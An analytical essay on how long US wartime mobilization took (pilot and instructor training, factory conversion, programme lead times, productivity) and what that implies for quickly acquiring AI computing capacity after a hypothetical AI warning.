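Before the war, Army pilots trained for 12 months. They learned to fly a light aircraft in the primary stage, a heavier one in the basic stage, and one that handled more like a combat plane in the advanced stage. The Army cut the course to nine months in July 1939 and to seven in May 1940, with ten weeks for each stage. Soon after Pearl Harbor, it cut each stage to nine weeks. The Army returned to ten-week stages in March 1944 and lengthened them to fifteen weeks after Japan surrendered.

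Total training time rose from 34 weeks to 36 despite the last wartime cut in flying training. From 1941 students also attended a preflight school, which taught mathematics, map reading and military discipline, and in March 1942 that course grew from four weeks to nine. The cut still freed flying instructors and training aircraft, which were much scarcer than classrooms.

The primary stage still needed about 60 hours in the air throughout the war, compared with 65 in 1939, while its classroom teaching fell from 225 hours to 84. Pilots who had earned their wings also needed more training before they were ready to fight. According to *Individual Training of Flying Personnel*, also from the official history, a new bomber pilot in May 1944 spent ten weeks learning to fly a particular combat plane and about twelve more training with his crew and unit. Together with the thirty weeks of flying school,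 this took a full year, not counting preflight school.

Basic training, shortened to nine weeks, did not leave enough time to teach both aircraft handling and flying in formation or by instruments. In 1943 the schools favoured handling, and combat units complained that new pilots were weak at formation and instrument flying. General Barton Yount, who ran the Army's flying and technical training, accepted the criticism in January 1944. *Training to Fly* (Cameron 1999) quotes him telling officers back from the front that meeting all their demands would take "about two years" per pilot.

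Flying training was also dangerous. In the year to June 1938 the Air Corps had 375 accidents in 591,000 flying hours, or 0.63 per thousand hours, about an eighth of the 1922 rate. Cameron's annual figures end there, but she describes very high crash rates during the war in training on the B-26, a medium bomber that landed much faster than other planes. The Army responded by accepting only volunteers for the B-26 and choosing the best graduates of the two-engine schools, and the accident rate fell. It could not have staffed its whole air force this way.

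More than 124,000 students, almost 40 per cent of those who began pilot training, failed or died during it between 1939 and 1945. Instructors judged flying ability by eye, and their standards varied with the supply of students. When there were too many trainees, headquarters told the schools to be strict, and when too many failed, it told the schools to fail fewer.

A shortage of young men who wanted to fly rarely limited aircrew training. In December 1942 about 93,000 recruits were waiting for places, and some had already waited six or seven months. By the following April the Army had sent more than 60,000 recruits to colleges, officially to fill gaps in their education but partly to stop draft boards from taking them.

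### How instructors multiply

New flying instructors have to come from a small group of pilots that everybody else wants too. In 1940 the Army planned to raise the number of instructors at its primary flying schools from 135 to 430. Keeping a qualified pilot as a teacher meant one fewer for the combat squadrons, but it let the Army train more pilots later.

Suppose the schools have 100 instructors with five students each and need 1,000 instructors. Five is a realistic load. Early in 1944 the primary school at Santa Maria, California, had 128 flying instructors and about 300 students in each class. If two classes overlapped, as they had in earlier years, each instructor had a little under five students. Suppose also that the course takes seven months and two of the five students fail. Each instructor then trains three new pilots per course, and the speed of expansion depends on how many of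 those pilots stay to teach.

| New pilots kept as instructors | Growth in instructors per course | Courses needed for a tenfold increase | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 times | 2 | 14 |
| One in three | 2 times | 4 | 28 |
| One in ten | 1.3 times | 9 | 63 |

In the middle row, each instructor adds one more instructor per course, so the number goes from 100 to 200, 400, 800 and then 1,600. If the schools keep a share *k* of their graduates as instructors, they have 100 × (1 + 3*k*)ⁿ instructors after *n* courses. Keeping every graduate increases the number of instructors fastest but sends no pilots to the front for more than a year.

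Shortening the course saves time in every round of training. With the peacetime course of 12 months, the case in the middle row would take 48 months instead of 28. Bringing in teachers from outside also saves time. If the schools could borrow 200 experienced pilots at the start, they would have 300 instructors, then 600, then 1,200, and would need two courses rather than four. The same arithmetic applies to any field that trains its own teachers, including AI safety research.

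The example optimistically assumes that a new pilot can teach at once. Most of the programme's first instructors had flown more than 1,000 hours, while a wartime graduate had flown about 200.

In October 1938 Arnold, the head of the Air Corps, asked the heads of three civilian flying schools to house, feed and teach Army students in the primary stage of pilot training. His training staff wanted to build more military schools instead, but he overruled them because construction would take too long. He had no money yet, so the owners had to risk several hundred thousand dollars each on his word that Congress would pay. Congress authorized the arrangement in April 1939, and nine schools started that July. There were 41 by Pearl Harbor and 56 in May 1943. Arnold said in 1944, "We could not possibly have trained so many airmen so quickly without these schools."

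He had some motive to praise his own idea, but the figures support him. The number of pilots graduating each quarter rose almost fourteenfold between the end of 1940 and the end of 1942. That is faster growth than in the middle row of the example, probably in large part because of the civilian instructors.

Airlines, aircraft makers, the Navy and the Army's own ferrying service all recruited flying instructors from the civilian schools. The airlines and manufacturers agreed to leave the schools time to train replacements. The Navy repeatedly promised to stop recruiting there but continued. Officials classed instructors as essential workers, but local draft boards sometimes drafted them anyway. The Army offered them places in its reserve, which would have protected them from the draft, but few joined before the end of 1942, partly because the public tended to see reservists as draft dodgers.

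The loop was worse for jobs that hardly existed before the war. The Army had taught bombardiers, the men who aimed the bombs, inside its combat squadrons and had no standard course or complete manual. It opened a school in July 1940 and moved it twice because of bad weather. By Pearl Harbor the school had trained 122 instructors and 204 other bombardiers. Ten new schools in the south-west then raised the total to 7,378 graduates by February 1943, and they kept some of their graduates as teachers.

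Combat units had to divide in the same way. The Army formed each new group around a few experienced men from an older one, according to *Combat Crew and Unit Training*. In 1941 one of the Army's air forces complained that it would be ordered to split a group before the new pilots had finished training.

By 1944 the schools had more capacity than the Army needed. The number of student pilots peaked at over 74,000 in December 1943 and fell to about 5,000 by August 1945. As with machine tools, demand for instructors depended on how fast the force was growing, so it collapsed once growth stopped.

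### Splitting skilled jobs

The quickest way to get more skilled work done was to reduce the skill each job required, as the Army did in its bombers. Before the war it preferred every flyer to be a pilot, but by 1943 most of a heavy bomber's crew were not pilots. A gunner's course took six weeks and a bombardier's took twelve, later eighteen. Many of these men had failed pilot training, so some of the effort already spent on them was still useful.

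Factory employers did the same. A craftsman who had made a whole part could set up the machines and do the hardest cuts, while newcomers each learned one of the remaining steps. Plants could then hire unemployed people first, and later women and migrants from farms and small towns who had never worked in a factory. The civilian flying schools solved their shortage of mechanics partly by employing women and organizing aircraft maintenance like a production line. Wright Aeronautical's main engine factory at Paterson, New Jersey, grew from 2,900 workers in 1936 to 18,000 about five years later, according to Training Within Industry's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant*. The factory moved people up to harder jobs as they learned.

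Splitting jobs did not always save skilled labour. In 1943 some flying schools tried having each instructor teach only a few manoeuvres, so that students passed from one instructor to the next. The instructors became better at their part, but the method needed more instructors and aircraft per student and was hard to schedule, and the Army dropped it.

Foremen who had never taught before did most of the training of new factory workers. The government set up Training Within Industry in August 1940 to help them. The War Production Board's *More Production Through Training* reports that industry lent the programme its training and personnel experts. The programme left the training of workers to their supervisors, and gave the supervisors three short courses on how to instruct newcomers, deal with the people under them and improve the way a job was done.

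The most quoted result concerns lens grinders, who traditionally trained for five years. One company cut this to between four and six months by the end of 1940 and to under six weeks by 1945, with much the same equipment and managers. Someone trained for six weeks almost certainly could not do everything a five-year craftsman could, so the comparison overstates how much the teaching improved. It does show how much of a skilled trade some workers might not need to learn.

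Evidence for the programme as a whole is weak. Its staff made little effort to measure production until Congress asked for results in May 1943, according to *Training for Impact*, a consultancy's account that favours the programme. The staff could not give totals, so they collected more than 600 voluntary statements from plants. Managers with good news were more likely to write in, and their plants would have improved anyway as workers gained experience. The programme was also short of money and trainers. About 11,600 firms applied, but only 7 per cent received all three courses.

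### Skills that employers had to take from other work

The wartime courses, and the trades that no short course could teach, fall into rough groups:

| Time needed | Skills |
|---|---|
| Weeks to about four months | One factory operation, aerial gunnery, aiming bombs |
| About six months | Aircraft maintenance (24–28 weeks), flying up to the award of wings |
| A year or more | Flying in combat |
| Several years | Toolmaking, engineering, physics, running a large plant |

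The Army needed four technical specialists for every man who flew, according to *Training of Ground Technicians and Service Personnel*. The first two rows of the table cover most of these specialists, so the Army could expand its ground staff quickly. Its technical schools produced 1,588 graduates in the second half of 1939 and 41,626 in 1941.

New toolmakers and engineers could not be trained in time. A toolmaker served an apprenticeship lasting years, and a student who began an engineering degree after the fall of France would normally have graduated in 1944. Teaching through the summers might have brought that forward to 1943, when most of the factories were already built. Programmes instead took toolmakers and engineers from other work, which was left with fewer of them.

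The Army had tried to train one such group in advance. Its Industrial College, founded in 1924, taught officers how to buy weapons and organize industry, and about 1,000 had graduated by the end of 1941. Gropman estimates that the Army had about 25,000 procurement officers during the war, no more than 2 per cent of whom could have attended the college. A small school can preserve a skill in peacetime, but the college would have had to be many times larger to staff a mobilization. Most of the other procurement officers learned on the job.

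The services also took teachers from the universities and schools that would have trained the next engineers. Preflight schools hired college and high-school teachers, some of whom then received draft notices or accepted commissions from the Navy. To keep its teachers, the Army made many of them officers and sent them back to the same classrooms. Universities also had to teach physics and mathematics to the 60,000 waiting recruits. The University of Chicago trained military weather forecasters while Fermi's team was working on its reactor there.

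Draft deferments could keep scientists and engineers in their jobs, but local boards decided each case separately and, as the flying schools found, did not always follow advice from Washington. Even a perfect system of deferments could not have given the country more physicists than its universities had already trained.

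## Which delays urgency shortened and which it did not

Physicists were an extreme case, and other delays were easier to shorten. The table below compares the main programmes, with months from the decision in brackets.

| Programme | Decision | First output | Full rate | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber | December 1941 | Small plants already running | About the end of 1943 (24) | Valves, pumps and other shared parts |
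| Detroit Tank Arsenal | August 1940 | April 1941 (8) | December 1942 (28) | Tooling and a change of tank |
| Liberty ships at Calship | January 1941 | February 1942 (14) | June 1943 (30) | Building and equipping the yard |
| Ammunition plants | June 1940 | 1941 | Late 1943 (about 41) | Plants that depended on one another |
| Willow Run | February 1941 | September 1942 (19) | August 1944 (42) | Design changes and labour turnover |
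| Atomic bomb | October 1941 | February 1944 (28) | July 1945 (45) | Unsolved science |
| Army pilots | May 1940 | July–September 1941 (14–16) | Spring 1944 (about 48) | Instructors and airfields |
| B-29 | January 1940 | July 1943 (42) | July 1944 (54) | An unreliable engine |
| Essex-class carriers | July 1940 | December 1942 (30) | No steady rate | Slipways, drawings and machinery |

"Full rate" means something different in some rows. For the atomic bomb it is the test in New Mexico, for the B-29 the 500th plane, for rubber the point at which output covered essential needs, and for Calship the delivery of its fastest ship. First output for pilots is the first quarter in which the schools met the target of 7,000 a year. The Army kept raising its pilot targets and needed far more ammunition in 1944 than in 1942, so those two programmes peaked late partly because nobody needed the full rate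 sooner. Differences of a few months between rows mean little.

The Liberty ship and synthetic rubber programmes copied a proven design or process and reached full output in two to two and a half years. The atomic bomb and the B-29 had higher priority than almost anything else, but took nearly four years or longer. Priority got a programme steel and machinists sooner, but unsolved technical problems also delayed the bomb and the B-29.

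### Delays that a decision could end

Disputes over profits and taxes held up aircraft contracts for a little over three months in 1940, and most followed within weeks once Congress changed the law. Congress had also relaxed the rules on bidding, and companies usually received their costs plus a fee of 4 to 7 per cent. Hacker says the Army later cut its buying rules from 1,500 pages to 100. Roosevelt suspended antitrust cases against firms doing war work, and the Ordnance Department set up committees where competitors could lend each other machinery and experts. One result was that about 100 large companies dominated the main contracts.

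These changes removed much of the decision time, but that was the shortest part of the lead time. The contracts for the new bomber plants came about six months after Arnold asked for the plants, and full operation came about 31 months after that. Signing the contracts on the day he asked would have cut the total by about a sixth.

Urgency also let builders work through the night. Contractors finished 57 per cent of the War Department's new plant construction in the 18 months between June 1940 and Pearl Harbor, or about 3 per cent a month. If they finished the rest by the summer of 1942, their pace rose to 5 or 6 per cent a month, not quite twice as fast. Night shifts probably explain only part of this gain, since contractors had already ordered many of the tools and drawings in 1941.

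The other main way to save time was to start one stage before finishing the last. The B-29 programme did this with Boeing's first plant, and the atomic project did it with its rival separation methods. Both programmes wasted money as a result. Ammunition production was wasteful too. Hacker reports that some plants cut their output within months of opening, and that only half of the 21 million tons of ammunition made during the war went overseas.

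### Delays that urgency only partly shortened

Newport News cut the time it took to build a carrier by more than two thirds, the largest cut among the cases here. But the later ships had to wait for a slipway, and faster building shortened that wait only as quickly as it freed the slipways, so the Navy waited longer for *Franklin* than it had for *Essex*.

Urgency also shortened training only so far. The Army cut five months from its flying course, but a new bomber pilot in 1944 still needed a full year to be ready for combat. Longer hours and splitting up jobs increased the output of existing instructors and toolmakers but did not produce new ones quickly.

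### Waiting for answers and for parts

Urgency shortened delays least where nobody yet knew what to build. Engineers could discover the xenon that stopped the Hanford reactor only by running a powerful reactor, and Los Alamos could not learn that the plutonium gun would fail until it had reactor-made plutonium. Finding the faults in the B-29's engine took thousands of flying hours. Some of this work could have started earlier with more money, but each step still had to wait for the one before it.

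Plants that relied on many suppliers faced a different kind of delay. Suppose a loading plant needs six inputs and each arrives on time in nine months out of ten. If the delays are independent, all six arrive on time in only 53 per cent of months (0.9⁶). Making one supplier perfectly reliable raises the figure to 59 per cent (0.9⁵). Speeding up the worst supplier helps much more if the others are already reliable, which is why officials found that solving one shortage often exposed another.

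The copper shortage affected many suppliers at once. Before the war, the joint Army and Navy board estimated that equipping four million men for two years would take 25,000 tons of copper. Hacker, citing Gropman, puts the actual need at almost ten million tons. Early in the war, many of the new ammunition plants had buildings and workers ready but ran well below capacity because they lacked copper.

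The same thing happened late in the war, when the need was clearly urgent. The Army had cut production of heavy artillery shells because its troops had fired fewer than expected in the early campaigns. After the landing in Normandy in June 1944, commanders asked for more than the factories could make, and by late 1944 the Army was rationing heavy shells in Europe. Builders were still adding shell capacity when Germany surrendered eleven months after the landing, even though the country by then had four years of experience and had made these shells before.

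### Early starts and late starts

The record before Pearl Harbor is not a fair test of what urgency can do, because urgency was not yet close to its maximum. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, the economic historian Field (2025) calculates that barely 5 per cent of real defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by December 1941. Field also notes that factories had by then delivered only one in twelve of the war's aircraft, and that machine tools were almost the only rationed goods.

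On the few comparisons available, programmes begun after Pearl Harbor did not move much faster than earlier ones, which suggests that a lack of urgency does not explain most of the delay. The Navy ordered the carrier *Bennington* eight days after the attack and waited 32 months for it, two months longer than for *Essex*. Rubber reached the required rate in 24 months, compared with 28 for the tank plant and 30 for Calship, but the margin is small and rubber plants are a different kind of factory. Programmes begun in 1942 had strong powers behind them, but they had to compete for steel, valves and workers that had been easier to get in 1940. The two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

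The early starts therefore mattered a great deal. The next table moves each decision to December 1941 and keeps the pace unchanged.

| Event | Actual date | Date if the decision had come in December 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| First tank from the Detroit arsenal | April 1941 | August 1942 |
| First ship from Calship | February 1942 | January 1943 |
| *Essex* enters service | December 1942 | May 1944 |
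| The four new bomber plants in full operation | Autumn 1943 | Late 1944 |
| Peak of munitions output | November 1943 | May 1945 |

The last date, the month Germany surrendered, is certainly too late, because a programme begun after Pearl Harbor would have had wartime powers from the first day. The best measure of how much time urgency alone could save comes from the Army's combat planes, whose later designs took a little over a quarter less time than the earlier ones. Taking a quarter off the 41 months between the Munitions Program and the peak gives 31 months, which would put the peak in July 1944. By this rough estimate, the work done before Pearl Harbor brought the peak forward by 8 to 18 months, probably nearer 8.

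The rubber programme took only 24 months, but that does not show that the whole economy could have peaked in December 1943 without an early start. The programme ordered its parts when most ammunition plants were nearly finished and machine-tool output was close to its peak. If every programme had begun in the same month, they would all have needed the same builders and tools at once. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, a conference paper, adds that many people had foreseen the shortage, so even this programme could have begun sooner.

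Field's 5 per cent fits this conclusion. Spending before Pearl Harbor was small because it went mostly on plants, tools and designs, which cost much less than the weapons they later produced. Hacker quotes the Army's own history, which describes the two years before the attack as "spent in preparation for production".

Household consumption suggests that urgency was not at its maximum even after Pearl Harbor. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, finds that real consumer spending was higher in every year of the war than in 1940, though he warns that price controls and rationing make the figures unreliable. The government could have taken more from households, which would have freed some workers and cloth, but it would not have produced many more turbines or toolmakers, and the orders of 1942 already exceeded what industry could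 fill. When another economic historian, David Mitch, raised the possibility that mobilization could have been more immediate in 1942 and 1943, Field answered that it was hard to see how, which seems right for most weapons.

### Business, the state and the "miracle"

Historians disagree about who deserves credit for the output of 1943. Arthur Herman, a writer of popular histories, credits business. His 2012 book, *Freedom's Forge*, attacks the belief that a competent federal government guided rearmament, according to Kirkus Reviews. Hacker quotes Herman's view that the cause "wasn't the war or government dictates or a supreme sense of national urgency" but mass production. Andrews's review of the book in the New York Times reported Herman's complaint that business had won the war and then lost "the narrative" to New Deal officials and economists who stressed government spending.

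Mark Wilson, a historian at UNC Charlotte, gives the state a much larger part in *Destructive Creation* (2016). Duncan's (2017) review quotes his description of business and government as "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter" partners. UNC Charlotte's *Historian's Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II* (2017) reports that Wilson found business leaders resisted wartime regulation and campaigned aggressively to advertise their own contribution while dismissing the public sector's. If he is right, the popular story of a business triumph comes partly from that campaign.

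The spending figures support Wilson's account. The government spent $12.7 billion on about 1,600 new factories, and at the end of the war it owned roughly a quarter of the country's manufacturing capital. Herman's explanation also fits 1941 poorly. American car makers already had the world's best mass-production lines, but they used them to make civilian cars until the government ordered them to stop.

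Herman has better evidence on what happened inside the factories. The government paid for Willow Run and the new bomber plants, but they ran far below capacity until companies had found enough managers and trained enough workers. Its main rationing system for metals also seems to have added little to total output. The government did the most to speed up decisions and pay for construction, while companies did the most to shorten the ramp-up.

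Accounts of business triumph also tend to understate the lead time. According to a picture caption in Herman (2026), in *The Private Sector Goes to War*, Ford had a factory turning out a bomber every hour in less than sixteen months. That factory, Willow Run, had not delivered a complete plane by then. In its best month, more than two years later, it made about one plane per working hour if it ran around 16 hours a day, so the caption is fair about the rate but wrong about how soon Ford reached it.

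Gropman rejects the word "miracle" and argues that American output was not especially high for a country with so many raw materials, such a large skilled workforce and two oceans to protect its factories from bombing. Growth looks spectacular partly because people measure it from the Depression. According to Hacker, Gropman found that industrial output had grown about as fast between 1921 and 1925, when the country was also recovering from a slump. Hacker also cites the economist Raymond Goldsmith, who found in 1946 that the main countries' munitions output at full mobilization was roughly proportional to the size of each country's pre-war industrial workforce multiplied by its productivity.

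The speed of the change in the 1940s is still admirable, because factories had to switch to new goods, while those of the 1920s recovered by making more of the same ones. But Goldsmith's comparison still suggests that a country's pre-war industry sets the level of output it can reach. He measured output at full mobilization, so we can't tell from his figures why countries took as long as they did to get there.

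Hacker calls the mobilization a success that depended on circumstances the United States no longer has. He puts the time from the Munitions Program to the autumn 1943 peak at roughly two and a half years, but the program began in June 1940, more than three years before the peak. Rockoff is more hopeful. He argues that if hard work and heavy spending made the mobilization succeed, the country could do something similar again, such as moving to renewable energy. His argument holds for the eventual result, but a country without idle factories and unemployed workers would probably need longer to reach it.

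### Did the rush make industry more productive?

In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) argues that American factories became less productive during the war, contrary to the usual account that wartime orders taught them to work better. He estimates that total factor productivity, the output from a given combination of labour and capital, fell by 1.4 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, and by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945. The second rate would leave productivity in 1945 nearly a fifth below its 1941 level.

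He uses a standard formula:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × growth in labour − 0.3 × growth in capital

Field prefers to compare 1941 with 1948 because both were close to peacetime years, with ordinary goods and prices. Output per hour hardly rose between those years, while capital grew by 6.75 per cent a year. More machinery should have raised output per hour, so the missing gain appears in the formula as lost productivity. Between 1929 and 1941, productivity had risen by about 3 per cent a year.

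Much of the fall to 1948 comes from counting government-owned factories, which raises Field's figure for manufacturing capital by 8 per cent in 1941 and 32 per cent in 1948. That difference accounts for about 0.9 points of the 1.4-point annual decline. If peacetime industry had little use for some of those factories, people working elsewhere may have been nearly as efficient in 1948 as in 1941. Field could answer that this is his point, because the country had paid for equipment that lost much of its value when the war ended.

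Field's wartime estimates are less certain, as he admits, because the value of different weapons is hard to compare. Suppose a factory cuts the labour for one bomber from 20,000 hours to 10,000, then switches to a larger bomber and cuts its labour from 30,000 hours to 15,000. The hours per plane fall in almost every month, yet the new bomber still takes 50% more labour than the old one did just before the switch. Productivity has risen since then only if the new bomber is worth more than 1.5 times as much as the old. Bombers had no market price by which to compare them, and government statisticians during the war simply assumed that munitions prices had not changed. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's argument.

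Field's result is consistent with the gains Ilzetzki found in busy aircraft plants, because a comparison between plants cannot detect a loss that affects all of them. Field attributes the loss to sudden changes of product and to the shortages, hoarding and stoppages that began in 1942. On this account, rapid mobilization raised output by using far more workers, materials and machines, but used them less efficiently than before.

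Costs did fall steadily for individual products, and *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines why. In peacetime, output tends to grow steadily, so it is hard to separate the effect of experience from that of general progress. Falling prices also attract more buyers, which can make larger output look like the cause of lower costs. Wartime orders avoided much of these problems because they depended mainly on the fighting and rose and fell sharply. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at about 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

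One study used 152 monthly records of labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, cost figures for more than 500 military products, and indexes of contract prices. Experience in making a product and a time trend common to all products each explained about half of the average fall in cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that a product's cost halves in two years while the total number built doubles six times, and that experience accounts for half of the fall in proportional terms. Each doubling then cuts cost by about 6 per cent. If a rushed programme ordered twice as many, the cost would fall to about 47 per cent of its starting level instead of 50. Larger orders would not speed up the rest of the fall, which depends on time.

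The averages also combine products that became much cheaper with experience and products that hardly did. The study could not separate workers' learning from better equipment or research that arrived as output grew, the same difficulty Thompson raised about the Liberty yards. Lafond and colleagues conclude that large orders are likely to cut costs only for products whose past record shows that experience helps, and new products have no such record.

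## Building computing capacity after an AI warning

An AI warning could be a company's discovery that its newest model can break into the systems that run a power grid, an AI accident that kills people, or a government forecast that a rival country will soon have far more capable AI. These events work as warnings only if the people in charge decide that they must act fast. Roosevelt took two years after Einstein's letter to reach that decision.

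Some responses would need a lot of compute. Defenders could use AI models to search software for weaknesses and repair them before an attacker finds them. Safety researchers would want to train and compare several versions of a model. Testers would have to run a suspect model many times, because rare failures are easy to miss in a few runs. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰), and each run of a long task may occupy chips for hours. A government might also want compute to overtake a rival, which could make the danger worse. Other responses need no new compute. If companies stopped training new models after a warning, for example, they would free chips for other work.

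Decision-makers could get compute by moving existing chips from other uses, much as Washington converted the car factories in 1942. They could also build new data centres and the plants that supply them, much as the Ordnance Department built new plants to make explosives.

### Reassigning chips that already exist

AI chips are easier to convert than car factories were. Many of Detroit's machine tools did one operation on one part, but a chip that answers customers' questions can run safety tests with different software.

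Small amounts of computing capacity are available almost at once. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates that the lead time for renting chips is about zero. Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a time for weeks or months, and Google Cloud takes bookings between six hours and three days ahead. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips running for two months could do about as much computing as the Chinese company DeepSeek needed to train its V3 model.

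Larger amounts would have to come from companies that are using the chips for something else. If a company with a million chips set aside a tenth of them for testing, that would be 100,000 chips, as many as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put into its first large data centre. If the managers agreed, the switch would probably take days or a few weeks, mostly to prepare the tests and find people to run them. If a government had to force them, it could take months, because officials would need legal authority and the companies might sue.

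An AI company that gave up a tenth of its chips while its rivals kept theirs would fall behind, as a car maker would have in 1941 if it had stopped making cars before the others. A rule covering every company would remove that disadvantage, but deciding to make the rule could easily take longer than reassigning the chips, as the decision took longer than the work in Detroit's simplest conversions.

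Reassigning computing capacity cannot add to the total, and it suits some work better than others. Testing and software repair divide easily among many sites, but training one very large model usually requires a huge number of chips, and the electricity for them, in one place.

### Waiting for electricity

Getting power is the slowest part of building a new data centre. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that builders put up the shell in 18 to 24 months in most American markets, but the average wait for electricity is four years, a figure from the property company JLL. The consultancy Pivotale AI, cited in Cyprus Mail's *Not just Nvidia* (2026), puts the wait at up to 24 months in some emerging markets and more than eight years in major developed ones. The largest cloud companies often want a site within six months.

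American regulators are trying to speed up the process for connecting large customers to the grid. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate grid, told six regional grid operators to defend their rules for these customers or propose new ones. In November PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, proposed studying new customers and new power plants together in a single 12-month process. PJM says this should be twice as fast as the present process, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), but it expects to take the first applications only in late November 2027. An applicant in that round would therefore finish the study in late 2028, two years after PJM proposed the reform, and might then have to wait for new lines and substations. The other operators' proposals vary,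 according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). They include special service for customers who agree to use less power when asked, which may let some data centres connect sooner.

A company can also generate its own power, but it must then wait for turbines. By July 2026, GE Vernova, one of the main makers, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). A workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory heard that some large turbines now take more than five years to arrive. *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) adds that smaller ones take 18 to 36 months, and that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at about two years in 2021 and almost five in 2025. Wood Mackenzie expects waits to start falling by 2027 as makers open new factories.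 If it is right, the turbine shortage will ease for the same reason the machine-tool shortage did, though much more slowly.

Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between the power line and the building, are also scarce. In the second quarter of 2025, Wood Mackenzie found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects a generator to the grid, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. The shortage has not obviously eased since. In 2026 the South Korean maker HD Hyundai Electric said it had more than three years of orders. Only one American company makes the special steel that most transformer cores need.

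RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* points out that generating power on site requires many of the same parts, so it does not avoid these shortages. Rubber plants similarly competed with escort ships for parts in 1942.

### Chips, memory and packaging

AI chips come from a few factories, which are already expanding as fast as they can. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, has nearly 20 projects under way, 13 of them in Taiwan according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). The table gives the announced dates for some new plants. The TSMC dates come from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026), and the memory plant date comes from The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026).

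| Plant | Volume production | Months from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | 1–6 |
| TSMC, second Arizona plant | Third quarter of 2027 | 7–9 |
| TSMC, another plant in Tainan | First half of 2028 | 13–18 |
| Terafab, Musk's planned chip factory | Second half of 2028 | 19–24 |
| SK hynix memory plant, Indiana | Third quarter of 2029 | 31–33 |

These dates are company plans, and Musk calls Terafab's schedule very uncertain. TSMC announced the second Tainan plant as an addition, after customers asked for more chips than it had expected. Starting production there in early 2028 would take much less time than the four to five years Epoch allows for a new factory. TSMC may have decided to build the plant some time before announcing it, and it already had builders, suppliers and trained staff in the city. Wartime aircraft makers that enlarged working plants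 had the same advantage over those that built new ones.

TSMC is also converting some older equipment in Taiwan to make more advanced chips, according to *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese news site NOWnews. This gives it extra output before the new buildings are ready.

A finished AI chip also needs fast memory, which TSMC joins to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Packaging capacity can grow fairly quickly. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates that it will more than double, from about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to a target of 227,000 in 2027. However, waits for the tools, previously three to six months, have reportedly grown to as long as eight.

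Memory is slower to expand. SK hynix, a leading maker, said in June 2026 that it would bring forward its plans for a large site at Yongin, South Korea, by 12 years, and that even this would not meet expected demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). It expects the shortage to last through 2030. A memory maker gains when customers believe that, because they sign long contracts at high prices. Some investors fear that all this building will end in oversupply (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). If there is a glut in 2028, anyone who needs memory after a warning that year will get it much sooner than these dates suggest.

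### The fastest data centres

Some companies have built much faster than usual. In 2024, xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus in Memphis, in 122 days. The company said it had been told to expect 24 months, according to an investors' presentation by the venture-capital firm BOND. Its next site, Colossus 2, was on course to reach one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). Four other sites of that size were also due to open in 2026.

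GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a wider range of construction times in Epoch's database of very large sites, from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

Colossus is good evidence that an ambitious company can cut building time by a factor of six, but weaker evidence about the whole lead time. xAI put the chips in an old Electrolux factory, so it did not have to put up a building, and the 122 days almost certainly leave out the months in which suppliers made the chips. The record time for the *Robert E. Peary* also left out earlier work. A company that builds quickly still needs chips and electrical equipment that others are waiting for. Suppliers can serve one customer ahead of the others, but a government that wanted ten such sites at once could not have all of them served first.

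A buyer who had ordered nothing before the warning would probably need two to four years to build a new gigawatt site. A buyer who already had chips, a site and a power connection might need one year. If the response also depended on new chip factories or large turbines, it would probably take four or five years.

### Epoch's argument that lead times will lengthen

In 2025 Epoch argued that waits for computing capacity would grow as AI companies spent more. Small projects can rent chips, but each step up in spending requires something that takes longer to build.

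| Main constraint | A company's investment in compute | Estimated lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

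Epoch's best guess from these figures was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors would not want to spend a thousand times more at once on a product that may not pay, so they would build in steps and see what each one earned before deciding on the next. Longer waits between steps would slow the growth of compute. Epoch started from OpenAI's compute, which was worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch estimated that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

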